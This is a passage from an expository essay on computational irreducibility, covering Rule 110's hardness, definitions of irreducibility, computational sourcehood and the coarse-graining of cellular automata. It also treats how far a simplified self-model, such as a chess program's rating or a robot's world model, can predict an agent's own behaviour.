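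Their result implies that predicting Rule 110 is *P-complete*, as *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if one can quickly translate every other problem in P into it. Predicting Rule 110 is therefore as hard as any problem in P.

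### What the hardness of Rule 110 proves

The time hierarchy theorem rules out a shortcut for Rule 110 as good as Rule 90's. Figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 needs about $t^2 \log t$ ticks to carry out $t$ steps of a Turing machine. If someone could predict $n$ ticks of Rule 110 from any starting row in about $n^{0.1}$ steps, they could get the result of $t$ steps of any Turing machine in about $t^{0.2}$ steps, which would contradict the theorem.

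Finding the colour of one cell after $n$ ticks by working through every tick takes up to $n^2$ operations, which is 1,048,576 for 1,024 ticks. The argument doesn't exclude a method that takes only $n$ steps, or 1,024. It also applies only to methods that work for every starting row. If the row is all white, for example, Rule 110 leaves it white forever, so its future can be predicted without simulating it.

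P-completeness is evidence against a different kind of shortcut that uses many processors. With one processor per cell, a computer can simulate $n$ ticks in $n$ rounds. For Rule 90, the jumps reduce this to about $\log n$ rounds. The class NC contains the problems that a computer with a reasonable number of processors can solve in at most some power of $\log n$ rounds. If predicting Rule 110 were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most researchers believe that P and NC differ, but no proof appears to have been published.

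AI systems have recently settled a related problem. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November 2026 that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. This is an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Nobody had proved that conjecture by 25 November, according to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026). A proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether P and NC differ, which depends on how much using many processors helps with problems that one processor can already solve.

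Even if P and NC differ, a parallel computer may still achieve a smaller speedup. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* examines whether a parallel computer could predict $t$ ticks of a grid of moving particles in about $t^\alpha$ rounds, with $\alpha$ below 1. It shows that $\alpha$ must be at least $\frac12$, unless another unproved conjecture about P is false. That bound would still allow a computer to predict a million ticks in about a thousand rounds.

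Being able to run any program proves even less, because a universal machine can waste most of its time. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that are P-complete to predict but take $n^k$ ticks to run $n$ steps of a Turing machine, for any $k$ the designer chooses. With $k = 3$, a thousand steps take a billion ticks. Anyone who knows the design can run the Turing machine directly and skip the delays. Universality therefore doesn't imply that one has to simulate every step, although *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine learning paper, infers from Rule 110's universality that one must do so "without shortcuts".

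### Defining "no shortcut"

Wolfram's informal definition is too strict, because a program can avoid passing through the same states as the original process without saving any work. For example, it might go through a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore require only that every program go through roughly the same states.

In their definition, a function $f$ is irreducible if any machine that computes $f(n)$ for every $n$ must first produce, in order, data that nearly amount to $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(n-1)$. "Nearly" means that one fixed program can quickly convert each piece of data into the corresponding value. If the fastest step-by-step calculation takes time $T(n)$, each conversion must take much less than $T(n)/n$, the average time per step.

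Nobody can compute an irreducible function significantly faster than by going through the steps. To prove this, we add the conversions to any machine that computes $f$. The result is a step-by-step calculation, which must take about $T(n)$ or longer. All $n$ conversions together take much less than $T(n)$, so the original machine must also take about $T(n)$ or longer.

Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any particular process meets their definition, but they suggested some candidates, including Rule 110, the $n$-th prime number and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The powers of 2 are a poor candidate because repeated squaring skips most of them. Ten squarings take 2 to $2^{1024}$, and with fast multiplication this method is much quicker than repeated doubling for large powers. Mathematicians can also find the $n$-th prime without listing all the earlier ones, though someone who didn't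 know how might think the process was irreducible.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, proposes another definition. A process $P$ is irreducible if, for almost all inputs $i$,

$$K(P(i) \mid i) \ge \text{Time}_P(i) - c,$$

where $K(P(i) \mid i)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input, $\text{Time}_P(i)$ is the number of steps $P$ takes, and $c$ is a constant. But $P$ is itself a program that produces the output from the input. The left side can therefore never exceed the length of $P$ by more than a constant, however long $P$ runs. A program that runs Rule 110 for a billion ticks is no longer than one that runs it for ten, if the number of ticks is part of the input. So a process that takes longer and longer as its inputs grow can't meet the condition. The definition confuses the length of a program with the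 time it takes.

Azadi also argues that if no program can always decide whether a system will ever reach a certain condition, the system must be irreducible from some starting states. A counterexample is a universal computer that waits twice as long before each step as it did before the previous one. A program that skips the waits can predict the computer's state at any tick far faster than the computer reaches it, but no program can always decide whether the computer will ever halt.

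### Whether brains are irreducible

*Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) quotes a passage in which Wolfram attributes the apparent freedom of the will to irreducible computation in the brain, though he wrote only that he strongly suspected this. Azadi goes further and calls the brain a prime example of irreducibility, but gives no proof.

A person with enough paper can carry out any program, so some of the things a brain can do must be slow to predict. A defender could raise this in reply, but it applies to brains that have been set suitable tasks, and it doesn't show that choosing lunch is such a task. Similarly, a computer can run any program but may spend all day running a predictable one.

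For a particular brain or machine, then, irreducibility is a hypothesis about a certain kind of decision. Repeated failures to find a shortcut are some evidence for it, and one reliable shortcut would refute it. Such arguments can depend heavily on their premises. In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) uses a theory of free action to derive that P and NP differ, but only under assumptions that Clech does not claim human decisions satisfy.

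### The simulation in the safe

Krumm and Müller argue that the time a prediction takes is irrelevant to whether a decision is someone's own. Their example is John, a cook who can make thousands of breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, a Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, scientists make a perfect scan of John and his apartment, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer calculate what he will make the next morning. John might feel that his thoughts that morning made no difference, since the computer needed only the data from the night before.

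Krumm and Müller say John should ask whether the computer could have reached the answer without going through something equivalent to his thoughts about his wife. If it could not, the process John identifies with is the source of the decision, and the safe merely contained another copy of that process. They call this property *computational sourcehood*. Unlike irreducibility, it also applies to slow predictions, which would have to contain the copy too.

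They conjecture that many programs have this property, meaning that any universal computer that reproduces such a program's output would, for most inputs, have to pass through exact copies of the program's successive states. The conjecture can't cover all programs. One of their counterexamples calculates an enormous prime number, then ignores it and outputs nothing, so a predictor can skip the calculation. The conjecture also applies only to a predictor that can reproduce every program. Lloyd's wife had to predict only one person's lunch, so even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't imply that she had a copy of Lloyd's deliberations in her head.

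Ordinary universal machines do behave this way. They keep a record of the simulated machine's state and update it one step at a time, and a simple procedure can read that state from the record. Krumm and Müller found it much harder to say what counts as a copy in an arbitrary computer. They first tried requiring that some simple procedure be able to read the copy, but two cases defeated this:

- *A clock* makes one mark per tick and does nothing else. A procedure could count the marks and run John's program for that many steps. It would take time only in proportion to the size of the record, about as little as any procedure that reads the whole record. The clock would then count as containing a copy of John, and of every other program.
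- *An encrypting computer* simulates John step by step but scrambles every part of his state that it isn't using at the moment. It does contain a copy, but no quick procedure can read it.

A time limit on the reading procedure thus accepts the clock, which contains no copy, and rejects the encrypting computer, which contains one. Krumm and Müller suggest requiring instead that the procedure preserve structure, so that a small change in John's state corresponds to a small change in the computer's. They have not found a satisfactory definition of a small change, and the conjecture remains unsettled.

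If the conjecture holds for some reasoner, a general-purpose simulator inside it could predict the reasoner's decision only by going through the same deliberation. By the time the reasoner learned the result, it would already have decided.

### A table and a search

Suppose a chess program chooses its moves from a table that lists a reply to each of 10,000 positions. If someone asks it tonight what it will play tomorrow in one of those positions, it can look up the answer. The lookup takes as many steps as tomorrow's decision will, but the program can do it a day early. It can know its reply to every position in the table, but not which position it will face.

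A second program searches for an hour, examining a million positions a second, and then plays the best move it has found. If it knows the position, it can also start tonight, but then it will have made its decision tonight. It can sometimes be certain which move it will play before the hour is up, for example if there is only one legal move. Otherwise, a position it examines in the last minute may reveal a better move.

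Whether the second program could be certain sooner depends on what it is searching. If it were choosing the highest of 3.6 billion sealed bids and had no other information about them, it would provably have to open them all, because any unopened bid might be the highest. But the value of a chess position follows from the rules of the game, so a better program might rule out billions of positions without examining them. The fact that this program takes an hour doesn't show that a better one is impossible.

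The second program could also be made like the first by running it on every possible position in advance and storing the results. It would then know all its decisions at once. But chess has more than $10^{40}$ possible positions, far too many to store in any computer's memory. The program saves memory by working out each move only when it needs it, so it doesn't know the move until then.

A game-playing program that has an hour to choose a move can guess after one minute that it will play the best move it has found so far. The guess will be wrong whenever the remaining 59 minutes lead it to a different move, and the program can estimate how often that happens from its earlier games.

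## Simplified self-models and what they leave out

A chess program that can't yet predict which move it will play may still be able to predict roughly how many points it will score in a match. It does this with a model of itself that leaves out every move. Such a model can be accurate only if the details it omits have little effect on the facts it keeps.

*Coarse-graining* replaces a detailed description with a smaller one that keeps only some variables. Let $f$ be the law of a world for one tick, $a$ its exact state, $P$ a rule for simplifying states, and $g$ a law for the simplified states. The coarse-grained model is exact if, for every state $a$,

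$$P(f^T(a)) = g(P(a)),$$

where $f^T$ means running the world for $T$ ticks. In words, letting the world run and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then applying $g$. Anyone who wants only the simplified facts can run $g$ and ignore the details.

If the world involves chance, $g$ gives probabilities. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a gas in two connected chambers. At each tick, one molecule is picked at random and may move to the other chamber. Forty molecules have $2^{40}$ possible arrangements, about a trillion, but the number of molecules on the left has only 41 possible values. That number predicts its own future as well as the full arrangement could. If 30 molecules are on the left, the next one picked is on the left with probability $\frac34$, whichever 30 they are.

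### A search through 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for exact coarse-grainings of the 256 simple automata that include Rule 90 and Rule 110. They divided each row into blocks of $N$ cells, assigned each block pattern a single new colour, and treated $N$ ticks as one. A coarse-graining succeeded if a block's next colour depended only on its present colour and those of the two neighbouring blocks.

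The search used two methods. For blocks of up to four cells, a computer tried every way of assigning black or white to the patterns. A block of four has 16 patterns, which allows 65,534 assignments, not counting the two that give every pattern the same colour. The second method allowed more than two colours. It began by giving two patterns the same colour. If that made some block's next colour ambiguous, the computer merged the conflicting outcomes into one colour, and it repeated this until no conflict remained.

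Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them with left and right or black and white swapped. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had only run out of computing power. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a faster program that rejects an assignment as soon as part of it leads to a contradiction. Song and Grochow searched all two-colour coarse-grainings with blocks of up to seven cells and found none for these 16 rules, but they could not prove that larger blocks would fail too.

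Rule 146 shows how coarse-graining can work. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black, and becomes white otherwise. The resulting rows look random. But if the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both neighbouring blocks are black too.

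This works because three black cells in a row can only come from five. A white cell that turns black has one black neighbour, and that neighbour turns white at the same tick because it has a white cell beside it. So if three cells in a row are black after a tick, the middle one was black before it, and so were both its neighbours. Those neighbours can stay black only if the cells beyond them were black as well. Every solid black stretch therefore loses one cell from each end every tick, and no new stretch of three or more can form.

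Changing a cell inside a white block, without making the block black, can alter a growing stretch of the row, but it never changes which blocks will be black. A model of a world can therefore safely leave out some details that have large effects on that world.

### Predictable because it leaves out too much

The model of Rule 146 soon has little left to predict. If the cells start with random colours, one block in 8 is black at first, but only one in 512 is black after three ticks. The cells still look random, even though almost every block stays white.

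Rule 110 is a more extreme case. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted it as irreducible because it can run any program, although that ability alone doesn't rule out every shortcut. In one of its coarse-grainings, a block of five cells is black if its pattern is 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the model correctly predicts that every block will be white after the first step, but it carries no information about which program the row may be running. Another coarse-graining merges only two of the 64 patterns of a six-cell block. The figure of 240 therefore includes at least one rule whose known simpler descriptions are either empty or still very detailed.

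Israeli and Goldenfeld's earlier *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* describes a less trivial case. Each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. A model that drops the letters predicts the digits easily. But the letters never affect the digits, so this world consists of two separate systems.

A model that gives every state the same label always satisfies the equation for exact coarse-graining, so the equation can't be used to separate useful models from empty ones. Rosas and colleagues add a measure of how much information the simplified description carries from one moment to the next. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. On a ring of cells, this never changes whether the total number of black cells is odd or even, so a model that records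 only whether the total is odd or even carries one bit. Under Rule 60, the total is always even after the first tick, so the same model carries no information. The measure excludes empty models, but whether the one bit is useful depends on what someone wants to know.

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, calls Wolfram's message about irreducibility misleading, because unpredictability depends on the level of description. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, yet their pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. This argument works for someone who wants to know the pressure, but not for someone who wants the output of a program running on Rule 110, which none of the coarse-grainings above provides.

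### A rating in place of the moves

Suppose a chess program is planning a match of 20 games against an opponent whose rating is 200 points lower. In the Elo rating system, a player with a lead of $d$ points has an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 200 points this is about 0.76, so the program should expect about 15 points from the match. If there are no draws and the games are independent, it will score between 12 and 18 points about 94 percent of the time.

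The program can calculate this forecast before the match without predicting any moves. Its rating summarises the results of games it has already played, including the effects of all the searching it did in them, so it doesn't have to repeat that searching. The calculation takes one line of arithmetic, whereas predicting its next move might take an hour.

### A world model that refers to itself

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of embedded agents, argues in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that most problems about such agents come down to simplification. A reasoner's map of the world generally has too little room for every detail, by the counting argument, so the reasoner has to discard information while keeping what it needs to answer some questions reliably. A street map of New York, for example, leaves out the potholes and power lines but still gives the distance between two addresses.

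Another of Wentworth's posts, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, proposes keeping the information that matters to things far away. Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can ignore the first few streets when planning the last few, because only the choice of highway and the rough arrival time matter at the other end.

The model also has to include the reasoner that uses it. In a discussion under adamShimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), Wentworth suggested that a model can do this by referring to itself, much as a quine does. The model is a finite program that can call itself. The reasoner evaluates it *lazily*, expanding only the parts that a question requires, because the full expansion would not fit in the reasoner's memory.

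For example, the robot's model of the room might describe the robot as "a machine that runs this model and presses the switch if the lamp would otherwise be off at tick 20". To predict the lamp's state, the robot works out whether the lamp would be off at tick 20 if the arm stayed still. If so, it concludes that it will press the switch. If the description were instead "a machine that does whatever this model predicts it will do", each attempt to predict the robot's action would require the same prediction again, and the calculation would never end.

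Self-reference therefore saves space, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoner can get an answer. Wentworth acknowledged that it was unclear how to make such calculations both correct and certain to halt.

In the same discussion, adamShimi suggested that a model could treat the reasoner as a black box and leave out its world model. Wentworth replied that the reasoner would still need to know which outputs its inputs lead to, and that it should also be able to learn from new evidence about its insides, such as a brain scan.

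### A different program with the same behaviour

adamShimi's post had originally claimed that a perfect model would need an endless series of copies, like Royce's map. Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent can have an exact model of its world without containing a literal copy of itself. Let $A$ be the agent's program, and let $A'$ be a different program that behaves in the same way. The agent can think of its world as $W(A')$, a program for a world with $A'$ in it. $A'$ can't contain the whole text of $W(A')$, since it is only one part of that text, but $A$ can.

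In the room, $A'$ might be the single instruction "press the switch whenever the lamp is off". $W(A')$ is that instruction plus a description of the lamp and the arm. The robot's actual program $A$ contains the text of $W(A')$ and uses it to work out when pressing the switch would light the room, so it also presses the switch whenever the lamp is off. $A$ is longer than $W(A')$, which is longer than $A'$, and none of the three contains itself.

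Nesov added that the agent needn't know from the start that $A$ and $A'$ are equivalent, although finding out would help it see the consequences of its actions. Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but it could be easy for a pair as simple as this one.

The reply shows that the text of an agent can be longer than a correct description of its world, but it doesn't refute the counting argument, which concerns states. $W(A')$ correctly predicts the lamp and the arm, but it doesn't describe the contents of a memory that runs $A$. It is a coarse-grained model that includes what the robot does but not how the robot works it out. If the lamp dimmed whenever the processor was busy, the two programs would have different effects on the room, and $W(A')$ could be wrong about the lamp.

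### An odd or even number of ones

Suppose a device will turn on a lamp at noon if a robot's 1,000 bits of memory contain an odd number of ones. The robot's self-model is right about 999 of the bits but leaves out the last one, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are. One value of the missing bit makes the total odd and the other makes it even, so the robot can predict the lamp no better than by tossing a coin.

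Even omitted bits that are nearly predictable can ruin the forecast if there are enough of them. Suppose the robot guesses $k$ missing bits, and each guess is independently wrong with probability $q$. Its forecast of the lamp is right if the number of wrong guesses is even, which has probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-2q)^k}{2}.$$

If each guess is 99 percent reliable, the forecast is right about 91 percent of the time with 10 missing bits, but only 57 percent of the time with 100.

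A much smaller model can do better if it records the right fact. The robot could record whether the number of ones in its memory is odd or even, and update the record whenever another bit changes. The record is in the same memory, so writing it might switch the total between odd and even. The robot can avoid this by using two bits, with 00 for "even" and 11 for "odd", since both add an even number of ones. With these two bits it can predict the lamp perfectly, while a model of any 999 bits may be useless.

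### An opponent who reads the dropped details

Suppose the chess program always answers a certain rare opening with the same losing move. Its usual opponents play that opening in only 1 percent of games, so the flaw has little effect on its results, and its rating already reflects that effect. Then an opponent gets a copy of the program's code, finds the flaw, and plays the opening in all ten of their games as White in a twenty-game match. The program loses those ten games and can expect about 7.6 points from the other ten, which is half the score expected from its rating for the whole match.

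When the lamp depended on a missing random bit, the robot's errors went in both directions. Here the opponent has made a rare detail common, and the forecast is too high in every such match, so playing more matches won't average out the error.

The threshold device had to read the forecast. So does an official in one of Wentworth's examples, who closes roads to make Google's traffic map of New York wrong. But the chess opponent needs only the program's code, so hiding the program's forecast gives it no advantage.

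A similar problem arises when someone uses a simplified model to predict the effects of a change. A faster processor and a repaired opening might raise the program's rating by the same few points, but only the repair would reliably stop this opponent. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) points out that most definitions of a simplified causal model don't cover changes that look the same in the model but have different effects, and proposes one that does.

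### How little the missing details must matter

Let $k$ be everything that a model keeps, $d$ everything it leaves out, and $p(k,d)$ the probability of some outcome given both. A reasoner that has only $k$ can forecast the average of $p(k,d)$ over the possible details, weighted by how likely each is. Call this average $\bar p(k)$. Now suppose that, for a given $k$, no change in the details alters the probability by more than $\varepsilon$. All the values being averaged are then within $\varepsilon$ of each other, so

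$$|p(k,d) - \bar p(k)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } d.$$

The features that matter to the question must therefore depend little on the details the model leaves out. In an exact coarse-graining, $\varepsilon$ is 0. The bound holds however likely the different details are, even if an opponent chooses them.

A weaker condition is enough if the frequencies of the details don't change. Leaving the details out then increases the forecast's expected squared error by the variance of $p(k,d)$. When the outcome depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, the probability is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the variance is $\frac14$, which is the entire squared error of a forecast of one half.

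In games without draws, the chess program's chance of winning is about 0.77 in ordinary openings and 0 in the losing one. Against its usual opponents, the variance is only about 0.006, but $\varepsilon$ is 0.77. Its rating therefore predicts its results well against those opponents but poorly against someone who has read its code.

Small errors can also build up when a model predicts many steps ahead. If its one-step predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any event, its $t$-step predictions are off by at most $t\varepsilon$. An error of 0.1 percentage points per step could grow to 10 points after 100 steps.

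A reasoner can't check these conditions with a self-model that has dropped the details. The chess program can estimate its average error by comparing past forecasts with results, but its past games may not include the opening that would make it lose. Limiting the worst case requires examining how the outcome comes about. The proof for Rule 146 does this, because it covers every possible row of cells, including rows nobody has run.
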